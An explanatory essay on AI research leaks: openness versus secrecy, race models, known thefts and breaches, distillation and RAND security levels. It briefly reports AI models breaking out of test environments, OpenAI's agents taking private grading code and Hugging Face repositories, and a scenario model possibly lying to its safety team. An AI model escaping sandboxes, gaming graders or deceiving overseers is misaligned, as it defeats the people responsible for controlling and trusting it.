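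By April, OpenBrain's safety team can't tell whether Agent-3 is honest or has only become better at lying. The company carries on anyway, and expects anyone who objects to prove that there is a problem. This resembles the leader in the model giving up precautions after a theft, but the theft may not be the reason. OpenBrain was already trying to start an intelligence explosion before February, and nothing in the story indicates that it would have been more careful without the theft. The government's first reaction is to improve security, which could protect what remains of the lead.

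AI 2027 has since added several notes about its dates. In July 2025, it reported that forecast changes had moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by 1.5 years, though 2027 remained a serious possibility. In November, it explained that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence at publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In December, it replaced an incorrectly drawn graph of AI progress and noted that Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 at publication.

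## Could open research be safer than secret research?

Leaked material can help a rival, as the race models assume, but it can also reach safety researchers, regulators and voters. Some people think AI would be safer if developers kept fewer secrets. If they are right, a leak might do little harm, or even some good.

### Which kinds of openness help

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers how several kinds of openness might affect two problems. The control problem is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control the AI to use it for the common good.

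| What the developer discloses | What Bostrom expects |
|---|---|
| Source code and science | Existing AI spreads faster, but rivals end up closer together, which makes the control problem harder |
| Data | Much the same as code, though many datasets suit only one application and some contain personal information |
| Safety techniques | Good, unless the disclosure gives away much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, because society can prepare but rivals may race harder |
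| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because rivals who trust each other have less reason to cut precautions |

Bostrom worries about code because developers with the same algorithms differ only in their chips and data, so more of them will be near the front at the end of the race. The leader may then be unable to pause. He imagines work on controlling the AI that takes six months and can begin only when the rest of the AI is finished. The leader could do this work and still be first with the 10-month lead used earlier to estimate the value of a theft, but not if a theft cut that lead to 5 months.

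A close race also makes it harder to use safety measures that weaken the AI. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer can use the safe one for a while only if no competitor is close behind.

Outsiders can probably help more with safety techniques than with performance. A developer finds out quickly whether its AI works well but gets much less feedback about whether the AI is safe, so it can fool itself more easily about safety. Outsiders can correct that bias. They may also care more about safety than the developer's staff do, since everyone benefits from it.

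Bostrom also notes that code released long before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread anyway by the time it mattered. An early leak may therefore do little to make the final race closer, while a leak in the last year could make it much closer. A thief is also unlikely to take the mixture that Bostrom recommends, because a rival would pay more for training code than for a risk analysis.

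### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the post that Hassabis sent to Musk, illustrates the same worry with a story about two researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control, and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. He would win any fair race because testing takes time, so the best hope is that the most talented researchers join Dr. Good and put her far ahead. But if she publishes her plans, Dr. Amoral, or anyone else less careful than she is, can download them and run the AI while she is still testing.

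Alexander says the story assumes that AI goes from below human ability to far above it very quickly, and that the result is hard to control. He concedes that openness makes the most sense if progress is slow and AI is easy to control. Many people would then have similar systems, and no one could gain too much power by owning the only one.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about speed. Alexander accepts that if progress is fast and AI obeys its owner, a villain could overpower a government before it could respond, and he says that we should not give the villain the research. Fast progress would therefore make open code dangerous even if the control problem were solved.

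If progress is slow and control is hard, Dr. Amoral's system would probably start to misbehave while people could still switch it off, and other teams would have AIs of similar ability to help contain it. Open code would still have drawbacks, but one download would be unlikely to decide the outcome. We can't tell which of these scenarios we are in, because estimates of how quickly AI could speed up its own research are too uncertain.

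In the story, Dr. Amoral also has a supercomputer. Today, anyone with a supercomputer like that would be a rival company or a state, and some of those are not especially careless.

### If everyone published everything

Bostrom expects open code to make the race more competitive, but Gan reaches the opposite result for a very strong form of openness. In his model, if three equal companies each publish every finding about capabilities immediately, none can get ahead, so they no longer have a commercial reason to hurry.

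Openness also gives each company less reason to do extra research. All three companies now advance together, at a pace set by their average effort. If one company does more research, it adds as much danger as before but gains only a third as much time. The companies therefore slow to the pace that a common rule would have set, and the share of computing power they devote to capability research falls from 50 percent to 0.06 percent.

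Gan lists several ways real openness falls short of this. A company that delays publication has a head start until it publishes. Companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the others publish. The companies he describes also all finish at the same time, whereas in practice the one with the most chips could use the shared findings first, in which case Bostrom's close race would be the better description.

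A single leak fits Gan's assumptions even less well, because the follower gets the leader's findings but keeps its own findings secret, so it can still win the prize by hurrying. Leaks would slow the race in the way Gan describes only if every company expected its discoveries to reach all the others almost immediately.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has proposed an arrangement closer to Gan's ideal. Under its Plan A, published in July 2026, the United States and China would regulate advanced AI together and slow it down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work.

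Alexander, who supports the plan and helped write it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both could inspect. The plan estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Dr. Amoral could read the research but would lack the chips to use it quickly. No such inspections exist today, so a leak would help any follower that already has the chips.

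### Safety methods that travel with the code

A careless team that steals a training program also gets the safety methods in it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that early thieves of reinforcement learning from human feedback could have improved their models' alignment as well as their usefulness. (Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.)

Both sides can use this example, because the theft would have made the follower both safer and faster. To see which effect matters more, suppose the leader's AI would have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and the follower's a 60 percent chance. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and the follower has a 10 percent chance of finishing first. The total risk is then 24 percent.

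A leak then gives the follower methods that cut its own risk to 40 percent but also help it catch up. The net effect on risk depends on how much it catches up.

| Follower's chance of finishing first after the leak | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 40% | 28% |
| 60% | 32% |

The leak lowers the total risk only if the follower's chance of winning stays below 20 percent. But if the follower had a 50 percent chance of winning before the leak, the total risk would start at 40 percent, and the leak could not raise it. These numbers are invented, and they apply only if the leader stays as careful as before. Based on them, leaked safety methods seem to do the most good when a careless team was already likely to finish first.

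The methods also have to work on models that know more than people do. Human feedback depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which gets harder as a model's knowledge surpasses theirs. Bostrom warns that if several teams copy the same code, their AIs may all share the same flaw.

The best reply to this argument is that the leader can publish its safety methods without the rest of its code. A leak adds only what the leader chose to withhold. The leak would be valuable if the leader was hiding good safety work for commercial reasons, but much less so if it withheld a method because the method also makes AI more powerful.

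### Keeping power out of one group's hands

Some people fear a monopoly on advanced AI more than a careless rival. When Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in 2015, Musk said that if everyone had AI, no small group could have "AI superpower". Altman expected many AIs to work together to stop the occasional bad actor. In July 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, similarly presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

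Alexander replied to OpenAI's founders that rule by one company would be bad, but much less bad than human extinction. He pointed out that the Soviet Union ended America's nuclear monopoly by stealing the bomb's design, and that the world survived. But an atomic bomb does not destroy half the planet if its builder makes a mistake. Alexander imagined a bomb that would, and that anyone could build from the parts of a Model T car. Sending the instructions to every household would end the monopoly, but it would also soon destroy the world.

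Fast progress makes open code more dangerous, but it also makes a monopoly more likely. In July 2026 an evaluator at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a small lead could quickly become overwhelming if progress accelerated steeply enough. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion therefore has reasons to want rivals both close behind the leader and far away.

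A leak of code alone would do little to prevent a monopoly, though. If the leader had far more chips and was going at full speed, it would soon be far ahead again.

Leaked ideas might instead help a different small group take control. Bostrom gives a simple model in which a team needs several key ideas to build advanced AI, and each researcher has the same chance of finding each idea. Suppose the AI needs five ideas and a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each one, and so a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding all five. A group of ten has a 65 percent chance of finding each idea, and about a 12 percent chance of finding all five. If a leak supplies four of the ideas, the lone researcher's chance of success rises to 10 percent and the group's to 65 percent. The leak therefore cuts the group's advantage from about 11,700 times the lone researcher's chance to 6.5 times.

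This matters only if chips are plentiful. If they are scarce, Bostrom expects shared algorithms to favour whoever is already rich and powerful enough to own the chips.

Having more owners also means more people could misuse the technology. Bostrom's example is an engineered organism that is cheap to make and very hard to defend against. If each owner had a 1 percent chance of releasing it in a given year, the chance of a release that year would be about 3 percent with three owners and about 26 percent with 30.

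A leak would do more good than harm only under fairly narrow conditions. One group would have to be close to permanent control, AI would have to obey its owners, and defences would have to keep up with attacks. The leaked material would also have to reach several teams with comparable chips, because a theft by one rival might only replace a monopoly with a race between two.

### What secrecy hides from outsiders

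The METR evaluator had just spent months on a public report about the risk of losing control of AI at leading companies. METR had to explain in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely connected to that risk. So it could ask about a known danger, such as whether a company's models reasoned in a form that people can't read, but it could not ask for a detailed description of the company's training process, even though that might have exposed dangers nobody had thought of.

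Lawyers and public relations staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact them. For several months only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the information. Once the evaluator could talk to more people, those people raised many new considerations. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking the owner which doors might be unlocked.

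*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper addressed to a leading AI research conference, describes the wider problem as an "evidential inversion". In safety research on the most advanced models, the most consequential claims often come with the least disclosure, although in most machine learning research people expect more disclosure when a claim has larger consequences.

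If all research were public, scientists could look for problems without knowing in advance what to ask. They could also check the government. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that anyone could then inspect the evidence behind a decision to ban a training method.

The evaluator admits that this would eliminate extremely valuable company secrets and a large part of the American lead over China. The evaluator therefore expects to settle for audits by outside organisations. Auditors working inside a company could see much of what a leak would reveal without passing it to a rival. They could also keep monitoring the company, whereas leaked code shows only what it was doing when the code was copied.

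A leak could still be worthwhile if a company were hiding a serious danger from its auditors, or had no auditors. For the leak to help, someone with the power to intervene would have to understand the material and act before a rival could use it. This would be easier with a memo about a failed safety test than with a large training program, which outside experts might need weeks to understand.

### Leaking on purpose to win support for a halt

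Samuel Shadrach, who wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI, argues that leaked information could help achieve that halt. Shadrach (2025) says he has sent messages with a guide for whistleblowers to more than 1,000 employees of AI companies.

A funding proposal on Manifund, a fundraising website for projects, describes how such a guide might change policy. The guide would make whistleblowing less risky and give employees moral support, making a leak more likely. The leaked information would then be published, and citizens in several countries would decide that AI risk is a top priority. The proposal puts the chance of success for the whistleblower's plan above 50 percent, but describes itself as an early version based largely on personal opinion.

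In the earlier example, a leak that raised the follower's chance of winning to 40 percent increased the total risk from 24 to 28 percent. If a halt would cut the risk to 5 percent, the leak would have to raise the chance of a halt by about 17 percentage points to offset the added risk. The halt would also have to bind whoever received the code, because a secret programme with the leaked material could otherwise use the pause to catch up.

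Events in 2026 suggest that people can raise public concern without releasing code. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the announcements caused concern about more harmful behaviour, and that both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards.

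Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. In September, some of his former colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). These statements would not help a rival train a better model.

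Neither of these cases led to a halt, so they don't prove that open warnings are enough. But they weaken the case for leaking technical secrets, because the evidence most likely to persuade voters is usually not the material most useful to a rival. An employee may also have a safer route than the press. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* describes a proposed American law that would let staff take trade secrets to oversight bodies but not publish them.

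### Informing the public without helping a rival

It is therefore useful to distinguish disclosures that tell people about a danger from disclosures that help someone build a more capable AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-level scale of disclosure that treats openness about evidence separately from openness about capabilities. Similarly, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that developers can publish general details of a risk without weakening security, especially when other models have already shown the same risk. It also warns that transparency alone does not make anyone accountable.

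| Disclosure | What the public learns | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own estimate of the risk | How worried the people closest to the work are | Almost nothing |
| Results of safety tests | What the model does wrong, and how often | Some idea of how far ahead the leader is |
| An incident report | How safeguards failed | Little, once the company has fixed the weakness |
| Results of training experiments | Little that a non-expert can use | Methods that work, and failures to avoid |
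| Training code | Possible hidden dangers, after expert study | Methods it can copy |

Even a short answer about a company's research can sometimes help its rivals, depending on what the answer is. METR asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta whether they used model designs that reason in a form people can't read, and all four said no. The public learned something important from this, while rivals gained almost nothing. If one company had said yes, the public would have had an even greater need to know, but rivals would also have learned that a leading company thought the design worth using.

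The distinction is hardest to apply to a safety method that also improves performance, such as human feedback. Its inventors could hardly have explained how it made models behave better without also telling rivals how to make them more useful. They published it in 2017, years before anyone had an AI that could do much AI research, so by Bostrom's argument about timing, publishing it then was probably low-risk.

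The choice would be harder if a developer discovered a similar method a few months before a possible intelligence explosion. The developer could publish test results showing which dangers the method reduces, and share the method with auditors and with rivals that accept the same precautions. Whether it should publish the method too depends on how much the method would speed up a careless team and how much safer it would make that team. A monitoring technique that slows a model down would be fairly safe to publish, because a follower could not use it to catch up. Publishing a training method that made models somewhat safer and three times as efficient could raise the total risk, even if its inventors developed it purely for safety.

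## What has leaked from AI developers so far?

AI companies have lost source code, hardware designs, staff conversations and, at least twice, model weights. No rival is publicly known to have used any of this to overtake the company that lost it. The table below lists the main incidents. A "repository" is where a company stores its programs and a record of every change to them.

| When | Developer | What got out | Who got it |
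|---|---|---|---|
| From May 2022 | Google | Documents on AI chips and data centres | An employee who was founding a company in China |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Staff discussions of its technology | An intruder whom executives took for a private individual |
| March 2023 | Meta | Weights of the language model LLaMA | Anyone who wanted them |
| January 2024 | Mistral | Weights of an older model | Anyone who wanted them |
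| Spring 2026 | Anthropic | About 512,000 lines of Claude Code | Anyone who wanted them |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Access to some repositories | Attackers who had tampered with software from another supplier |
| May 2026 | Mistral | Source code | A thief, with a sale reported in September |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Access to its main internal repository | Three security researchers, who told the company |

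### Research and training methods

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in May 2022, he had copied confidential files from Google's network to a personal account. The files described the company's AI chips, the equipment that connects them and the software that lets thousands of chips work on one training run. While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job at one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

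The files dealt more with computing infrastructure than with AI models. A rival would not have learned from them how to train a better language model, but they might have helped it use a large number of chips more efficiently. Ding's start-up did not become a known competitor of Google. It would have needed a manufacturer for any chips it copied, and money for a data centre.

The 2023 intruder at OpenAI took less than Ding did, but the material was closer to the research. The intruder got into an online forum where employees discussed the company's work and copied details of how its technology was designed. According to CryptoSlate, summarising a New York Times report, the intruder did not reach any code or the systems on which OpenAI builds its AI. TechSpot also reports that the intruder did not reach the servers with the source code.

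Executives told the staff about the breach in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI, because they saw no link to a foreign government. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024.

Staff conversations can be valuable to a rival, as code can, because people discussing a project tend to mention which ideas worked. There is no public sign that this intruder passed anything to a rival. If executives were right about who the intruder was, the intruder also lacked the chips to use the information.

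Hacktron, a small security company, got much closer to the code. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how Hacktron's researchers took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees on 25 July 2026 and used one of them to reach OpenAI's main internal repository. They proposed a harmless change to prove they had access, then stopped. The work took them less than 72 hours, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI fixed the problem on its side about 14 hours after their first report and later paid them $6,500.

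People disagree about how valuable the repository is. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that it contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets" (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*). OpenAI told reporters that the repository holds only some of the company's code, without the model weights or critical details of its models, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls (AsiaOne, 2026, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*).

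Both descriptions could be accurate, since a repository can contain many useful methods without containing the best ones. But five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have put off some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material, as AsiaOne points out.

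Accounts also differ on what the researchers read. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, writes that they stopped short of reading source code. 张, retelling the Wall Street Journal's report in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, writes that they read some files through ChatGPT and stopped when they realised the files might be sensitive. OpenAI's review found only "limited" reading of records about its repositories and of changes to the code. In both accounts, the researchers gave nothing to a rival.

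What the incident implies about other attackers is more worrying. Three people got in within three days, partly through a flaw in an image-processing program. According to Deutscher, the program's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier. A state's hackers could have looked for the same route, and they would not have reported it to OpenAI.

Some thieves may be able to learn an AI developer's secrets without stealing its code. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, who has not been convicted, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The court filing also describes searches for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, so whoever planted the recorder may have been more interested in business plans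 than in research. But a recorder could also pick up research secrets if people discussed them in the room.

AI agents have also taken code. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its own agents had retrieved private grading code from its systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents downloaded four private repositories from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

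### Product code

The largest of these code leaks happened by accident at the end of March 2026, when Anthropic published an update to Claude Code, its coding agent, with a file that let anyone recover the program's source code. The company blamed human error in packaging the release. People copied the code to public websites within hours, and Anthropic could not get every copy taken down.

The leak contained about 512,000 lines. At 40 characters a line, that is about 20 megabytes, or 20,000 times the one kilobyte of research notes that Dean used as his threshold for a serious loss. But Claude Code is a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. The leak did not include Claude's weights or the method Anthropic used to train it.

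A rival could have learned how Anthropic divides a long task into steps, or what it tells the model to do when a command fails. Such details might have improved a competing product within days, but they would have helped less with building a stronger model, and competitors already had good harnesses. OpenAI and Google had published the source code of their command-line coding agents, which suggests that neither company saw much value in keeping this sort of code secret.

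An intelligence explosion might make harnesses more important. If an AI company ran thousands of agents on its research, the software that coordinated them could affect how much useful work they did. A leak of the private system a company uses to automate its experiments would then matter more than a leak of the coding tool it sells.

The two thefts of May 2026 are harder to assess. One reached some of OpenAI's repositories through a supply-chain attack, in which attackers tamper with software that many companies use in order to get into those companies. The other was from Mistral, a French AI developer. How much either theft could help a rival depends on whether the repositories held training code or ordinary product code, and the number of stolen repositories isn't enough to tell which.

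The reported sale of Mistral's code in September shows how stolen code could reach a company or state that would never have risked the break-in. The code was four months old by then, so a buyer would have lost part of the advantage, unless it contained something that nobody else had found.

### Model weights

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's model weights as of December 2025. The 2026 incidents described here don't change that. Ding copied documents, Anthropic released a program by mistake, and in the Hacktron case, OpenAI's main repository contained no weights.

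Weights have leaked in other ways, though. In two cases, the developer willingly shared the files and somebody else passed them on without permission. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online under another name, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it.

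After LLaMA's weights leaked, hobbyists had the smaller models running on laptops within weeks. The leak did not help anyone catch up with the leader, because LLaMA was already behind. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, less than two weeks after the leak. Meta apparently did not consider the leak a disaster, because it let almost anyone download the next version that July.

The Mistral leak was similar. Mensch described the model as an old one, and the leaked copy was a compressed version. We can learn little from either case about what would happen if a rival or a criminal got the weights of the best model in the world, especially one that could do AI research.

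### Distillation

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without getting its code or its weights. The rival sends the stronger model, the teacher, a large number of questions, saves the answers, and discards the ones that look wrong. It then trains its own model, the student, to write the same answers. For each answer, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(next word | question and the answer so far)

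Here *p* is the probability the student gives the word the teacher wrote next, and the sum runs over every word of the answer. If the student gives each of the teacher's words a probability close to 1, the loss is close to 0.

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google named the method in 2015. In their version, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to answers it did not choose. Suppose a teacher is 70 percent sure that a photograph shows a wolf and 29 percent sure that it shows a dog. The student can learn from those numbers that wolves look like dogs, which it could not learn from the word "wolf" alone. A developer can use this version with its own models, but a rival that uses a commercial chatbot usually sees only the words, so it needs more examples to learn the same thing.

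Training one model to imitate another can be very cheap. In March 2023 a group at Stanford University paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate 52,000 examples with one of its models, then used them to fine-tune the smallest LLaMA model. The resulting model, Alpaca, often answered questions much as OpenAI's model did.

Later that year, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues found that such students had mostly learned the teacher's style. Human judges liked their answers, but on tests of factual knowledge and other skills that the examples did not cover well, the students closed little or none of the gap with the teacher.

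Reasoning models made distillation more powerful. These models write out text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Training a student model on these traces exposes it to the teacher's method as well as its answers, including how the teacher checks its work and responds to mistakes.

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected traces from one of Google's models for just 1,000 questions and used them to fine-tune an open-weight model, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The open-weight model's score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15. It presumably had most of the mathematical knowledge already, and training on the traces made it better at applying that knowledge.

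When DeepSeek published its reasoning model, R1, it compared copying a stronger model with learning from scratch. It gave one version of a mid-sized model a long course of reinforcement learning, in which the model practised on problems and was rewarded for correct answers. That version scored 47 percent on the same competition. Another version, trained on R1's output, scored 73 percent. For a team with a modest model, copying a stronger one worked much better than learning from scratch.

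A developer therefore has good reason to keep traces private. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage among other factors. An October 2026 report of exposed reasoning traces matters because a rival could train on them directly.

Companies have also accused rivals most openly over distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might have. According to OpenAI's *Security* news page, the company disrupted another coordinated campaign in September 2026.

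These are accusations by competitors, and even if they are correct, outsiders cannot tell how much of the accused companies' progress came from distillation. The accused companies also do a lot of their own research and publish some of it. They would probably have built good models without Claude's answers, but somewhat later.

Distillation lets a rival copy many of a released model's skills by querying it, so the rival gains less from stealing the model's code. If the leading developer used its best models only inside the company, to speed up its own research, rivals could not query them and would have to get at the company's systems or staff. They would also have more to gain from theft, because the developer's lead would be larger.

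Distillation also leaves the rival dependent on the leader, so to start its own intelligence explosion, the rival would need research methods that work without anyone to copy.

### Why the public record is weak evidence

The incidents that become public are an unrepresentative sample, so these cases don't show that leaks are mostly harmless. Accidents are visible to everyone, security researchers like Hacktron's publish what they did, and prosecutors describe their cases in court. A foreign intelligence service doesn't disclose its thefts, and it is more likely than the people behind these cases to pass what it takes to a team with enough chips.

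Even some of the known cases stayed secret for a long time. Google did not notice Ding's copying until December 2023, about a year and a half after he started, even though he was on the company's own network. OpenAI knew about the forum intrusion for more than a year before the public did. AsiaOne reports that former OpenAI employees had warned management that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information "with relative ease". OpenAI says it invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states. The warning does not prove that anything was stolen, but it makes the lack of known thefts less reassuring.

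The lack of public reports is probably only weak evidence that no theft has given a rival an important training method. Suppose someone puts the chance of such a theft at 50 percent. If these thefts have only a 10 percent chance of becoming public, hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 47 percent. If they have a 90 percent chance of becoming public, hearing of none should lower it to about 9 percent. Nobody knows the true rate, but for thefts by a careful state it is probably closer to 10 percent.

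The gains a company makes from stolen research are even harder to detect than the theft itself. A company that improved its model with a stolen method would call the result its own research, and most of its staff might believe that. A rival's sudden progress is not good evidence of theft either, because developers often arrive at the same idea within months of each other.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, but this lag doesn't show whether Chinese developers have stolen much from American ones. It is consistent with their having stolen a great deal but being short of chips, or having stolen nothing and being good at research.

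We can learn more from the leaks that everyone could use, such as Claude Code's source and LLaMA's weights. If leaks like those could transform a small team's prospects, some small team would probably have shown it by now, but none has become a leading developer. This is reasonable evidence that leaking product code, or the weights of a model that is already behind, does little to change who leads. It is much weaker evidence about training methods, because no leading developer's complete, current set is publicly known to have leaked.

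There is also little sign so far of the indirect route, in which a leading developer hurries because it has lost its advantage. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, and in September several heads of AI companies supported slowing down. But other events that summer, including the agents' attack on Hugging Face, also encouraged these responses, and a company that had quietly shortened its safety tests probably wouldn't admit it.

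The race may already be making leaks more likely. AsiaOne reports that Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", and that some employees left meetings thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. If they are right, competition weakens security and lets more secrets out, which could bring rivals closer together and intensify the competition. The models of racing described earlier leave out this feedback loop because they treat the leader's lead as fixed before the race begins.

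All of these leaks also happened before AI could do all of AI research. A training method leaked in 2023 could help a rival build a better chatbot, but one leaked from a company whose models were about to automate its research could help a rival automate its own. The record contains no leak from a company at that stage.

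## How could a developer keep its code and research secret?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in November 2017 in reply to an AI researcher's question, lists six requirements for a good AGI project. Two of them, closed research and operational security, concern secrecy. Closed research means a project keeps its ideas within a trusted group unless it decides to release them. Operational security means outsiders can't steal its code, or enough information to rebuild the code within about a year.

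| Grade | Closed research | Operational security |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff accept that some colleagues want secrecy, and a researcher can decline to publish at some personal cost | Strangers can't wander through the building |
| Improving | People who understand the need for secrecy work in a closed group, with management's approval | The project encrypts its files, and members of the closed group sign nondisclosure agreements |
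| Adequate | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people see only what they need | A major government could not steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Excellent | (no such grade) | Military-grade protection |

For a project's security to count as "adequate", Yudkowsky wanted everyone on the project to pass the kind of vetting governments use for secret work, and the code to run in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks. He doubted that a project should aim higher, because only a state or something like it can provide military-grade protection, and he thought a project would struggle to find one it could trust with an AGI. He also warned that when two projects merge, security falls to the lower of their two standards, because the less careful project brings in unvetted staff.

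The grades are strict because Yudkowsky expected a dangerous period of at least a year in which the project would have an AGI it could not yet use safely. During that time, anyone with the code could strip out the safety measures, run it at full power and destroy the world. He thought a leak to the public would then certainly be fatal. A leak to several states very probably would be too, because at least one would misjudge the danger and each would fear the others. He thought that even a leak of the key ideas might let another team build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour. He gave no calculation for that figure, and he left out how many chips the thief would have, which now matters a lot.

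### Who might try to steal it

Yudkowsky described a secure project but gave few instructions for building one. The RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is much more practical. It extends a 2024 RAND framework for protecting model weights to cover algorithmic insights.

The researchers held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts, ten in person and ten separately, judged which attacks each kind of attacker could carry out and how well different sets of defences would stop them. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings to find defences that were too weak or stronger than necessary.

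The study lists 44 routes of attack. The 2024 framework contained 38 of them, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords and bribing staff. Five of the six new ones are ways to obtain a small amount of information. An attacker might watch or listen from outside a building, hide a recording device inside it, read a screen over someone's shoulder, draw out a secret in conversation or learn it from a former employee. In the sixth, an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

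The researchers did not test their recommendations by trying to break into companies that follow them. Most of the experts worked in security and only one listed expertise in AI research, so the group was probably better at judging attacks than how much a defence would slow research.

RAND's scale of attackers, called operational capacity (OC), has five levels.

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
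|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal gang, industrial spies or a disgruntled employee | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking group or intelligence agency | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
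| OC5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders belong in OC3 even if they have little money, because they already have access. The most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a few at OC5. A developer whose secrets interest a state should therefore expect attacks at OC4 or above. If some secrets are worth $100 million, as Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a $10 million operation that stole one could return ten times its cost.

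### Five levels of protection

For each kind of attacker, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight security level (ISL) that would probably stop it, but they say only that the top level could "plausibly" stop most OC5 operations. The levels are cumulative, so a company at ISL3 also does everything in ISL1 and ISL2.

Suppose 30 researchers at a large developer invent a training method that needs much less compute than their rivals' methods. The table shows how the RAND measures would apply to these researchers.

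| Level | Who may read about the method | Where the team may discuss it | What happens when a researcher leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Any employee who can log in | Almost anywhere inside the company | The researcher still has to honour a nondisclosure agreement |
| ISL2 | The 30, and anyone they agree has a need | On encrypted company channels, but not by text message or personal email | The company withdraws all access, collects devices and asks for confirmation that no private copies remain |
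| ISL3 | People on a formal list, which software enforces | On company devices, in rooms that outsiders can't see into | Removal from the list closes every connected system at once |
| ISL4 | People on the list, but nobody can open the most sensitive material alone | In soundproof rooms without Wi-Fi or personal phones | Hidden marks in each copy can help trace any document the researcher took |
| ISL5 | Cleared staff who have no access to other top secrets | Only inside approved, isolated buildings | Someone moving to another secret project may first have to wait out a cooling-off period |

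At ISL1, the company also asks for a second proof of identity at login and runs software that looks for intruders. At ISL2, it encrypts every device that holds research and can remotely erase a lost phone or laptop. Many AI companies probably take these precautions already.

ISL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders. The company checks the backgrounds of new staff and bans USB drives. Monitoring software flags departures from an employee's normal work, such as suddenly opening files from an unfamiliar project. Companies in defence and other sensitive industries already have similar rules.

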